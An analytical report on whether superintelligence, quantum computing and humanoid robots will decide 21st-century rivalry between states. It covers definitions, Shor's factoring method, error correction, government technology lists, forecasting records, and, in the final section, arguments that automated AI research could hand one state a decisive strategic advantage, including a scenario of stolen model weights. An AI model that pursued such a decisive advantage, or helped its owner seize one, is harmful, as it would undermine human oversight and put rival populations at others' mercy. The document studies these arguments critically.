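# Superintelligence, quantum computing and humanoid robots as decisive technologies of the 21st century, and the record of forecasts about them

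## What the three technologies are and what "decisive" could mean

Governments and analysts often single out artificial superintelligence, quantum computing and humanoid robots as the technologies that will decide economic and military rivalry in the 21st century. Superintelligence would be artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. A quantum computer uses the physics of very small systems to solve certain problems that are out of reach for ordinary computers. A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person so that it can work where people work. Forecasts about all three go back decades and are hard to compare because forecasters often use one word for several things.

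### AGI, HLMI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has the most definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses it for a system that performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. The report adds that the first AGI will be superhuman at many things, since current models already are.

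Artificial superintelligence (ASI) lies well above that. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) quotes an older survey that defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which an ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because with later technology the experts might build an ASI and give it the problem. Systems that excel in only one domain, such as the Go program AlphaGo, do not qualify.

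The term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) comes from surveys of AI researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, told respondents that HLMI exists when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Müller and Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), had used a less demanding definition, machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The two definitions are easy to confuse, and the RAND study gives both under the same name. The stricter one also covers manual work, so a system could in principle be superintelligent at intellectual work and still fall short of HLMI because it could not wire a house.

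Small changes in the wording of a question change the answers a lot. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation, whereas the HLMI question was about every task. The two describe nearly the same event, yet the typical forecasts for them were decades apart, and the researchers could not explain the gap.

### Quantum computers

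An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each 0 or 1. A quantum computer stores it in qubits, which can be in a weighted combination of 0 and 1. These weights, called amplitudes, describe all the qubits jointly, so a full description of n qubits takes about 2ⁿ numbers. Reading the machine gives only one outcome, with a probability that depends on its amplitude, and the rest is lost. The programmer therefore has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out, which requires a problem with the right kind of structure, so a quantum computer cannot solve every problem by trying all the answers at once.

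Researchers know of few such problems. In the panel discussion *Future of Quantum Computing* (Aaronson, Childs and colleagues, 2025), Andrew Childs said that quantum computers offer no significant speed-up on problems without special structure. Scott Aaronson said the biggest applications are simulating quantum systems, which matters for chemistry and materials, and breaking public-key encryption. *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (Sevilla and Riedel, 2020) compares the quantum computer to a graphics processor, a specialised part that works alongside an ordinary machine. *Myths around quantum computation before full fault tolerance* (2025) reports that nobody has yet proved an exponential speed-up for a complete application in machine learning, optimisation, chemistry or materials science that would guarantee substantial commercial value, though it does predict useful speed-ups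 eventually.

Governments are most concerned about the use of quantum computers for codebreaking. Public-key encryption lets strangers communicate secretly over the internet. Anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. In the widely used RSA system, the published key contains a large number n, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key.

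Shor's *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* showed how a quantum computer could find the prime factors of a number n. Shor's method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern, a step that *An Introduction to Quantum Computing for Non-Physicists* says most factoring algorithms share. The method takes successive powers of a chosen number x and keeps only the remainder after dividing each by n. Eventually the remainders reach 1 and start again. With n = 33 and x = 5, they run 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20, 1, so the pattern has a period of 10. The remainder halfway through is 23. Subtracting 1 gives 22, which shares the factor 11 with 33, and adding 1 gives 24, which shares the factor 3, so the two primes are 11 and 3.

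The method works because, for an even period r, the product (x^(r/2) − 1)(x^(r/2) + 1) is always a multiple of n. Some choices of x give nothing useful, but when n is the product of two different odd primes, a random x succeeds at least half the time. When n has hundreds of digits, an ordinary computer can do every step quickly except finding r. For that step, the quantum computer holds a huge range of exponents in combination and computes the remainders for all of them together. It then applies a Fourier transform, which makes the amplitudes largely cancel except near values that reveal the period. The number of quantum steps grows only slightly faster than the square of the number of digits in n, far more slowly than the number of steps in the best known ordinary methods.

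A variant of the algorithm breaks elliptic-curve encryption, the other main public-key system. Symmetric encryption, in which both sides share one secret key, is much less exposed. The main defence is post-quantum cryptography, which consists of encryption and signatures that run on ordinary computers and rest on problems that no known quantum method solves efficiently. A machine able to break today's public keys is called a cryptographically relevant quantum computer. Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026), in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*, estimate that such a machine would need from a thousand to a few thousand logical qubits. Those would require at least several hundred thousand physical qubits, and perhaps millions.

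The difference between those two counts comes from errors. A physical qubit is a single hardware unit, such as a trapped ion or a tiny superconducting circuit, and estimates of the resources needed for an attack usually assume that each physical qubit fails about once in a thousand operations. Troyer, Nayak and Martinis (2026), in *Scalable logical qubits*, expect useful work to begin at around 100 logical qubits with about one error in ten billion operations. Large-scale chemistry and codebreaking would take more than 1,000 logical qubits with at most one error in 10¹⁵ operations.

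Error correction reduces errors by spreading one logical qubit over many physical qubits. A quantum computer cannot copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring the state directly can disturb it, so the machine measures extra qubits that reveal errors without disturbing the data. An ordinary computer then works out the correction. Adding qubits also creates more opportunities for errors, so the scheme helps only if the physical error rate p is below a threshold p_th. Below it, the logical error rate is proportional to (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2), where d, the code distance, is the smallest number of physical faults that can corrupt the logical qubit undetected. Raising d by two divides the logical error rate by p_th/p.

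In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (2026), Lavasani, Reed and colleagues tested this on a trapped-ion machine at the company Quantinuum. As they went from 13 to 37 to 73 physical qubits for one logical qubit, the error rate per round of correction fell from 0.055% to 0.0038% and then to about 0.0005%, a factor of roughly 12 at each step. The 73-qubit figure is rough because it rests on only three failures in 29,000 runs. According to *Practical Error Suppression and Mitigation for Reliable Quantum Computing* (2026), Google's earlier superconducting memory had an error rate of about 0.143% per round with 101 physical qubits, and its error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 at each step.

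That factor largely sets the size of a useful machine. If each company's factor held at larger sizes, which nobody has yet shown, reaching one error in ten billion rounds would take about 430 physical qubits per logical qubit with Quantinuum's code and error rates, and about 5,200 with Google's. A qubit count therefore means little without an error rate, even for logical qubits. The company QuEra has shown a processor with 48 logical qubits, but as *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) explains, that experiment detected errors and discarded the affected runs instead of correcting them. Doing this in a long computation would mean discarding almost every run.

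### Humanoid robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), in *Humanoid Robots* (2025), defines a humanoid as a robot with a human-like appearance, typically with two arms, two legs, a torso and a head, that can do tasks in unmodified human surroundings. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) defines humanoids by function. The robot should be able to use human-scale doors, stairs, furniture and tools, and its posture and movements should be easy for people to interpret, but it does not need a realistic face.

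Not all humanoids have legs, either. The machine in *From Legs to Wheels* (2026) has two arms, grippers and a head on a vertical lift, and it rolls on a wheeled base, yet people in the field call it a "mobile-base humanoid". Any count of humanoids depends on whether it includes such machines.

A robot with human reach and hands could in principle move from one job to another in existing buildings, using existing tools. A conventional factory arm is fast and precise, but engineers have to arrange the work around it. Wheels are efficient on flat floors but poor on stairs. The human shape may also help with training. *Humanoid World Models* (2025) notes that humanoid robots can imitate human movements directly, which makes demonstration data fairly easy to collect.

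The humanoid form has considerable drawbacks. Repeated footfalls use energy and complicate movement, especially over long distances, according to *X2-N* (2026), which describes a robot that can switch between legs and wheels. A humanoid that loses power can fall on somebody. In 2025 a battery charge did not last a full working day, and IFR did not expect humanoids to match industrial robots in speed, precision or reliability. It expected them to complement existing robots, not replace them. The case for humanoids is therefore strongest where the work varies and rebuilding the workplace would be expensive, and much weaker in a purpose-built factory or warehouse.

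### Three senses of "decisive"

In the strong sense, a decisive technology gives its holder the power to override all rivals. Writers on AI call this a decisive strategic advantage. No technology has ever given one state that power over the whole world. The nearest case is the American monopoly on atomic weapons, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. Even during those years, the United States did not dislodge the Soviet Union from Eastern Europe.

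The middle sense requires only a lasting shift in the balance of power between major states. Britain's lead in steam power and mechanised industry caused such a shift in the 19th century. It put Britain ahead of its competitors for decades but did not enable it to dictate to them.

In the weak sense, a technology is decisive if it becomes one of the main sources of growth or military strength for everyone who adopts it. Electricity is the standard example. Economists call it a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions.

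Much disagreement arises because people switch between these senses. Evidence that AI will raise productivity everywhere supports only the weak claim, because if every major power adopts a technology equally fast and well, all of them grow richer and their ranking stays the same. A critic who shows that rivals will soon copy an invention has countered only the strong claim. The definition of ASI does not settle whether it would be decisive, because it describes how well a system performs. Genewein and colleagues stress that even a system far beyond human level would not be omnipotent.

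### Four dates that forecasts confuse

The "arrival" of a technology can refer to at least four events: the first demonstration, the first useful product, wide adoption, and a measurable advantage for the adopters. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between when a capability exists, when it is deployed, and when it starts to affect society. In their example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

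The gap between a demonstration and a product is especially wide in quantum computing. Sevilla and Riedel distinguish "quantum supremacy", which means solving a problem, useful or not, that ordinary computers cannot feasibly solve, from solving a problem that matters for reasons outside quantum computing. Google claimed supremacy with a sampling task that had little use of its own. DARPA, the American defence research agency, considers a quantum computer to have reached "utility scale" when a computation is worth more than it costs, and Troyer and colleagues use the same test.

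The survey questions on HLMI concern a point at or even before the first demonstration. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption". They counted an individual task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, do it within a year, so such a forecast can come true without anyone building anything.

The delay between adoption and advantage varies too. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, according to research that Sarma and colleagues cite. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. But fast adoption doesn't by itself give a country an advantage, especially when a rival's citizens can use a similar product.

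As of December 2026, the three technologies are at different stages. AI systems are widely used and outperform people at many cognitive tasks, including research mathematics, but Genewein and colleagues judged in June that they were not yet general enough to be AGI, let alone ASI. Quantum computers have logical qubits that become more reliable as they grow. The machines have at most a few thousand physical qubits, far too few to break commonly used encryption. Humanoid robots can walk, balance and handle objects, but their designers still struggle to combine efficient movement with dexterous work.

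### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if it includes an event, a deadline and a test that outsiders can apply. "Robots will transform industry" has none of these. AGI forecasts are hard to score for the same reason, so forecasting platforms have to replace AGI with narrower, checkable criteria. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes the predicted dates earlier, because a narrower target is easier to reach.

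It also helps if the forecaster states a probability. We can then judge a set of forecasts by their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should happen.

The Brier score grades each forecast separately. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives an event 10% and it happens, the score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. If it does not happen, the score is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Some writers add up the scores for both outcomes, which doubles these figures.)

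A single score shows little, since unlikely things do happen. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of ten events and one occurs. The average score is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01)/10 = 0.09, a good result despite the one bad miss. A rival who gave 90% to the event that occurred and 1% to each of the others would average about 0.001. Both forecasters are fairly well calibrated, but only the rival identified which event was likely to happen, which a government choosing between technologies would want to know. Most forecasts about these three technologies give a year without a probability, and many of the deadlines are decades away.

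## The view that a few technologies will decide the rivalry between states

Government officials rarely attach a probability to a technology, but they publish lists of the technologies they consider critical. These lists are a kind of forecast, and officials often use strong language when presenting them. In November 2025 Emil Michael, the US undersecretary of war for research and engineering, cut the Pentagon's critical technology areas from 14 to six. According to DefenseScoop, Michael said that "14 priorities, in truth, means no priorities at all" and that the six would bring "the most decisive advantage on the battlefield".

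Other governments make similar claims. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, aims to "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition", as translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) quotes an earlier American strategy that calls economic and technological preeminence "the surest way to deter and prevent a large-scale military conflict". Most such statements use "decisive" in the middle sense, to mean causing a lasting shift in the balance of power.

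### How the argument runs

The argument is that a lead in a technology with many uses gives a state an advantage in many fields at once. A better torpedo helps a navy fight at sea and does little else, whereas better AI could help a country design products, run supply lines, analyse intelligence and direct weapons. Chinese planners take this idea furthest. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the Five-Year Plan, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society describes AI as the plan's "organizing logic", which ties together science, industry, public services and government. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan.

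Reach alone would not keep a leader ahead, so the argument also depends on returns that grow with scale. In manufacturing, unit costs often fall by a roughly constant fraction each time cumulative output doubles. If that fraction is a fifth, a company that has built eight times as many robots as its rival is three doublings ahead, and each robot costs it 0.8³, or about 51%, of what the rival pays. It can charge less, sell more and move further ahead. Research may work in a similar way, because the best laboratories attract the best people and the most money. The argument's weak point is the assumption that experience stays inside the country. Engineers change jobs, scientists publish and competitors take products apart, so a follower can often make its first units for less than the leader's first units cost.

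Control of key inputs also gives a state power over its rivals, because it can withhold what they need. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and the White House strategy warns that adversaries could use their control of the mining and refining of critical minerals to disrupt other economies.

But using this leverage tends to weaken it. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in the DigiChina forum that American chip controls have pushed Beijing to get more out of the hardware it already has by pooling computing power nationally and moving companies onto shared cloud services. Triolo sees the same pressure behind the plan's emphasis on a complete domestic supply of chips, software and data. The outcome depends largely on whether the leader can turn its control of an input into a lasting advantage before the target finds a substitute.

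### Whether the technologies reinforce one another

The last step in the argument is that the technologies strengthen each other, so a country that leads in all of them gains more than the sum of the separate leads. James Giordano of the US National Defense University makes the military version of this case in *Convergent Critical Technologies Part 1* (2025). He describes a crisis in which quantum sensors pick up faint signs that an enemy is preparing its strategic forces. AI combines these signs with other intelligence, chooses targets and plans hypersonic missile strikes. Lasers and microwave weapons protect forward bases, AI reroutes supplies, and biomanufacturing provides medicines in case of retaliation. Giordano adds that developers are already building prototypes of such combinations, and that the side with the first working quantum systems will gain "decisive intelligence and operational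 security advantages".

This scenario includes no humanoid robots, and its quantum component is a sensor, not a computer. A version covering superintelligence, quantum computers and humanoids has to be assembled from separate claims. In it, AI would design chips, materials and machines, and would control the robots. Quantum computers would simulate molecules and break a rival's encryption. The European Commission, the EU's executive, expects quantum technologies to bring faster drug discovery and "ultra-advanced batteries" (*Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*). Better batteries would let humanoids work longer, and humanoids could build and staff the factories, laboratories and data centres that AI and quantum computers need.

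These links vary widely in strength. The one from AI to robots is strong, since a humanoid without capable software is little use. Robots could help AI in turn by collecting data about the physical world and doing construction work, but they would first have to become much more reliable. The link from quantum computing to AI is weak on present evidence, because nobody has proved an exponential speed-up for a complete machine-learning application. Quantum codebreaking would help a state's spies and might let them steal a rival's designs, but it would not otherwise make AI or robots improve faster. Quantum computers and humanoids have hardly any direct connection.

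The technologies seem to be linked mainly through AI rather than in a loop, and Giordano too calls AI the "primary integrating layer". If nearly every link runs through AI, a lead in AI might be enough to decide the rivalry without the others, which is a problem for the view that several technologies will decide it together.

### What governments actually list

The White House published its latest list of critical and emerging technologies in August 2026, as an appendix to the strategy. CADE's *White House revises US critical technology priorities for national security* reports that this revision, the first since 2024, cut the number of categories from 18 to 14. *War Department narrows technology development focus to half dozen areas* (Lopez, 2025) describes the Pentagon's own, shorter list. The European Commission proposed a Quantum Act on 25 November 2026 and began preparing an investment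 fund for strategic technologies. The EU documents cover a narrower field than the other three, so a technology's absence from them means less.

| Document | Advanced AI | Quantum computing | Humanoid robots | What else ranks as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US critical-technology list, August 2026 | Yes; the strategy also names AGI as potentially transformative | Yes, within quantum information technologies | Not by name; "robotics and embodied intelligence" is a subfield of AI | Biotechnology, chips, nuclear energy, space, hypersonics, directed energy and six other areas |
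| Pentagon priority areas, November 2025 | Yes, as applied AI | Partly, within "quantum and battlefield information dominance" | No | Biomanufacturing, contested logistics, directed energy, hypersonics |
| China's 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Yes, throughout; a brief mention of exploring AGI | Yes, including fault-tolerant universal machines | Yes, by name | Chips, biomanufacturing, fusion, hydrogen, batteries, brain-computer interfaces, 6G, aircraft, drones, space |
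| EU Quantum Act and equity fund, November 2026 | Through the fund | Yes, the main subject | No | Quantum sensing and communication, post-quantum cryptography |

None of these documents singles out superintelligence, quantum computing and humanoid robots as a group, and none sets superintelligence as a goal. The closest American equivalent is the White House strategy's group of three "potentially transformative" fields, which are AI, biotechnology and quantum technologies. Biotechnology or biomanufacturing appears on both American lists and in the Chinese plan, so biotechnology has a stronger claim to being an official priority than humanoid robots do.

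Only China names humanoid robots. Its planners want to speed up their "upgrading and commercialization", and they list embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body) among the industries of the future, alongside quantum technology and fusion. Robotics in general appears in a separate group of emerging industries that are closer to market. The plan's strongest language, a call for "decisive breakthroughs" through "unconventional measures", is about other technologies: chips, machine tools, precision instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. China has depended on foreign suppliers for several of these. Beijing's most urgent concern therefore seems to be the third step of the argument, control of inputs, as a country whose supplies others can cut off.

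American officials are more cautious about quantum technology than their speeches suggest. The White House strategy names 12 of the 14 areas on the list as enabling technologies for battlefield dominance, leaving out biotechnology and quantum. A table at the back of the strategy marks several of quantum's security uses as yet to emerge. ExecutiveGov's *DOD's Emil Michael Unveils 6 Critical Tech Areas to Advance Military Capabilities* describes the Pentagon's quantum area as tools for keeping communication, navigation and control of the radio spectrum working under attack, and does not include codebreaking in that description.

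The same strategy also contains a good argument against the strong sense of "decisive". It points out that to neutralise American nuclear forces, an enemy would have to find submarines, destroy dispersed missiles and catch bombers on alert, and that "No single breakthrough defeats all three." The White House wants to build similar redundancy into other critical systems. If rivals do the same, a lead in one technology, or even several, will be much harder to turn into dominance.

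The EU's proposed €50 billion fund would invest in AI and other strategic technologies as well as quantum, although the headline of Euronews' *EU unveils €50 billion quantum industry investment plans* (2026) attached the whole sum to quantum. The fund's size depends on the next seven-year EU budget, which leaders are still negotiating. *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026), on the investor site HedgeCo, reports that Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen called €50 billion a "starting point". The Quantum Act has no fixed budget and needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry* (2026). The EU and its members had already invested more than €11 billion in quantum technologies in the five years to mid-2025. The Commission believes Europe does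 good research but struggles to turn it into products, a problem that more invention would not solve.

The lists are flawed as forecasts. No outcome could disprove the White House's list, which includes technologies that "are or may become critically important" to national security. The lists also reflect what each government thinks it can influence. The August revision removed batteries from the American list, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR*. Five months earlier, China had made new types of battery one of its ten priority new industries. Each choice may be sensible for the government that made it, but the two lists cannot both be right about which technologies will decide the rivalry.

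### The Critical Technology Tracker

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, publishes the most widely quoted evidence on which countries are ahead. Its Critical Technology Tracker covers 74 technologies. For each one, ASPI counts how many of the most-cited 10% of papers over five years come from each country. It rates a technology's "monopoly risk" as high if the leading country publishes more than three times as many of these papers as the runner-up and has at least eight of the world's top ten institutions in the field.

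In the March 2026 update, which covers 2021 to 2025, China led in 69 of the 74 technologies, up from 66 in the previous edition. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, published in ASPI's own The Strategist, reports that the technologies at high monopoly risk rose from 33 to 41 and now include advanced robotics. The United States still leads in quantum computing. Asia Times listed it among the eight technologies the country led in the previous edition, and it is not one of the three that have since passed to China.

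ASPI's data support a weaker conclusion than the one it draws, which is that in many fields the question is no longer how to compete with China but how to avoid depending on it. The institute explains that its tracker measures the intensity of research, not a country's current technological level, and treats the first as an indicator of the second. The two can differ widely. China has just overtaken the United States in influential papers on natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, but Chorzempa notes that observers still commonly describe Chinese AI laboratories as fast followers of the American ones. Leading companies have good reasons to keep their best results secret, and a count of papers leaves out whatever they don't publish.

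Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology writes in the DigiChina forum that state universities and institutes produce a much larger share of breakthroughs in China than in the United States, where companies do more of the work. Academics publish more readily than companies do, so the tracker probably also makes China look stronger than its industry is. Murphy adds that Chinese policymakers have long worried about the gap between discovery and application, and he reads the new plan as a tacit admission that the gap is widening. Researchers also tend to cite colleagues in their own country, which raises the citation counts of any country with a very large number of scientists. A tally of first places gives every technology the same weight, regardless of how much it matters for power.

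The tracker may still give useful early warning. ASPI points out that Iran ranked fourth in influential research on drones and swarming robots between 2011 and 2015, years before Iranian drones became important in war. But this is one success, picked in hindsight from many rankings. A proper test would count how many of all the leads recorded ten or fifteen years ago turned into better products or weapons.

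### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Governments have long tried to choose decisive technologies, and some of their choices can now be judged. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year programme to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The first four generations had used, in turn, vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips. The new machines were meant to reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate between languages. The engineers chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. To speed this up, they designed special hardware with many processors.

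Japan had recently caught up in memory chips with the help of a state-organised research programme. In a 1983 book, the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan might do the same in computing as a whole. The United States responded to the threat with its Strategic Computing Initiative, and Britain with the Alvey Programme.

By 1992 the project had spent roughly $400 million and produced working parallel machines, but no computer that could converse or translate as its planners had hoped. Ordinary workstations had become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted special hardware, and the ministry offered the software free to anyone. The rules-based approach also worked poorly for language and speech, and the systems that eventually handled both well learned from large amounts of data.

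The planners correctly identified AI as an important field and saw the value of parallel hardware, on which modern AI depends, but they chose the wrong method and expected success about three decades too early. When the technology worked, companies in other countries gained most. It is therefore easier for a government to identify an important technology than to predict how and when it will work or ensure that its own companies benefit.

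### An American list from 1990

In 1990 the US Department of Commerce published *Emerging Technologies*, a survey of 12 fields that it expected to matter by the end of the decade. The department warned that on current trends the United States could fall behind Japan in most of them before 2000. The table gives a rough judgement of how each field has turned out.

| Technology on the 1990 list | What became of it | Who gained most |
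|---|---|---|
| Advanced materials | Spread gradually, for example in carbon-fibre aircraft | Several countries, Japan strongly in carbon fibre |
| Superconductors | Remained mostly in specialised magnets, such as those in hospital scanners | No clear winner |
| Advanced semiconductor devices | Became essential to nearly every industry and weapon | United States in design; Taiwan and South Korea in manufacturing |
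| Digital imaging | Screens and cameras became universal | Japan, then South Korea and China |
| High-density data storage | Made cloud computing and smartphones possible | United States, South Korea and Japan |
| High-performance computing | Became essential to science and later to AI | Mainly the United States |
| Optoelectronics | Carries most internet traffic; also gave efficient lighting | Several countries |
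| Artificial intelligence | Disappointed for about two decades, then became central | United States, with China next |
| Flexible computer-integrated manufacturing | Spread gradually through factories | Japan and Germany, later China |
| Sensor technology | Became cheap and went into phones and cars | Several countries |
| Biotechnology | Changed medicine and farming, more slowly than enthusiasts hoped | Mainly the United States |
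| Medical devices and diagnostics | Grew steadily | United States and Europe |

Eleven of the 12 technologies became important, and only superconductors clearly fell short of the hopes of the time. This record is less impressive because the categories are so broad. "Advanced materials" could hardly have failed, and the list gave no dates by which a particular material or device had to succeed. The AI entry would have looked like a miss in 2000 and counts as a hit only because the check takes place in 2026.

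The warning about Japan was a bolder forecast, and it proved inaccurate. American companies regained the lead in worldwide chip sales in the early 1990s and went on to dominate personal computing and the internet. The list had no separate entry for software or computer networking. The collapse of Japanese property and share prices, which no list of technologies could have captured, also caused much of the country's relative decline. Memory chips are a particular problem for the idea that scale locks in a lead, because Japanese companies held most of the world market in the late 1980s and South Korean ones overtook them within about a decade.

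The official record supports the weak sense of "decisive" fairly well, but the middle sense much less, because officials who chose the right fields still misjudged which country would benefit. Two cases cannot settle the matter, and someone who examined aircraft or nuclear weapons might be more impressed by state planning. But both cases closely resemble the technologies on today's lists.

### What would count against the view

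The view can be tested only with deadlines, because a supporter can always reply that the decisive moment has not arrived yet. If research leads compound as ASPI expects, by about 2035 China should hold a clear lead in products or fielded weapons in most of the 41 technologies listed in the tracker as at high monopoly risk. If American, European or other Asian companies still compete on equal terms in most of them at that point, a lead in influential papers will have been a poor predictor of power.

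The loss of leverage from controlling inputs would be just as easy to observe. If China mass-produces chips close to the best in the world without foreign equipment, or other countries build enough mineral refining to do without China, that leverage will have been temporary. The view would also be weakened if followers kept matching each breakthrough within a year or two at lower cost, since the returns to scale would then go to everyone.

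If the technologies reinforce one another, as claimed, progress in one field should visibly speed up the others. If quantum computers become useful for chemistry in the 2030s but AI and robotics advance no faster than they would have anyway, there will be no reason to treat the technologies as a package, and each one's place on the lists will need a separate justification. The view that these technologies will decide the rivalry between states will be wrong, even if they all work, if the balance of power shifts for reasons that appear on none of the lists, as it did between the United States and Japan in the 1990s.

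## The view that superintelligence would settle the contest by itself

A state with good enough AI might not need to lead in the other critical technologies, because its AI could develop them. Several influential writers go further and expect superintelligence to be decisive in the strong sense, meaning that its first owner could override all rivals.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this idea in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), which made "decisive strategic advantage" the standard term for it. In Bostrom's account, much depends on how long AI takes to get from roughly human level to superintelligence. If it takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the next one starts, but if it takes decades, several projects will probably be making the transition at the same time.

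Bostrom expressed the speed of an AI's improvement as the skilled effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Once the AI does most of this work itself, each improvement adds to the effort, so progress accelerates unless the difficulty grows at least as fast.

Later writers applied this reasoning to the United States and China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that automated researchers could fit a decade of progress in AI methods into a year or less. One chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, forecasts "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a similar course of events month by month. In it, AI systems take over research at a fictional American company and speed it up by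 50 percent at first and eventually about fiftyfold.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, nominally equal to a million researchers. They point out that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit ten years of AI development into one, and that this could give one state a "strategic monopoly", with all rivals at its mercy.

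The argument has four steps: AI automates AI research, the research speeds up, a small lead grows into a large gap in capability, and the AI's owner uses that gap to gain weapons, cyber power, economic growth, and better quantum computers and robots. Critics object to each step. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that people who feared China would reach AGI first often didn't specify what advantages it would gain.

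### How three months could become fifteen

Suppose the leader's AI becomes able to automate research three months before the follower's, and the leader's research then runs five times faster. By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader has made 3 × 5 = 15 months of progress at the earlier pace. In general, a lead of L months and a speed-up of s produce a gap of L × s months.

The table measures progress in months of ordinary research, starting from the point at which the leader automates its work.

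| Calendar months since then | Leader | Follower that also speeds up fivefold | Follower that speeds up only twofold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| 12 | 60 | 45 | 18 |

A follower with the same speed-up stays 15 months of progress behind, but it reaches each point three calendar months after the leader. The leader has only those three months to act before its rival has an equally good system. If the follower speeds up only twofold, its delay keeps growing and exceeds eight calendar months after a year. A lasting lead therefore requires the leader to stay faster than its rival.

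Computing power is the most obvious reason one side might stay faster. According to CFR's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in large clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%. But the leading American companies divide their country's share among themselves. A follower can also catch up by theft. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal an American model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

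The example also assumes that automation arrives all at once. In practice, companies sell AI systems long before those systems can do research unaided, so followers can also use them to speed up their work. The gap at the moment of full automation would then matter less than it does in the table.

### Whether AI can speed up its own research that much

An automated researcher can read, write code and plan quickly, but it must still wait for experiments to run. If experiments take a fraction f of research time and AI makes everything else s times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1/(f + (1 − f)/s). When experiments take half the time and the rest goes 100 times faster, research is only about twice as fast. A fivefold speed-up is impossible if experiments take more than a fifth of the time.

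AI could get around this limit by choosing better experiments, so that it needs fewer of them. Researchers call this skill taste. The *AI 2027* team considered it essential. In their view, research without it would meet "sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks" (quoted in the LessWrong essay *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*).

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this skill by giving AI models eight research problems on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model being tested described an experiment, a separate AI system wrote the code for it and ran it, and the model used the results to plan the next one. Each attempt was limited to five days and 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also paid 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two on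 each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

The main measure was the computing time needed to reach a given score. A model had a multiplier of 2 if it took 10 hours to reach a score that took the expert 20. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, doubling took 14 months.

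In the example above, cutting the time for experiments by a factor of 2.3 would raise the overall speed-up from about 2 to about 4.5. Taste could therefore turn a modest acceleration into one large enough for the argument, if the result also holds at the leading laboratories.

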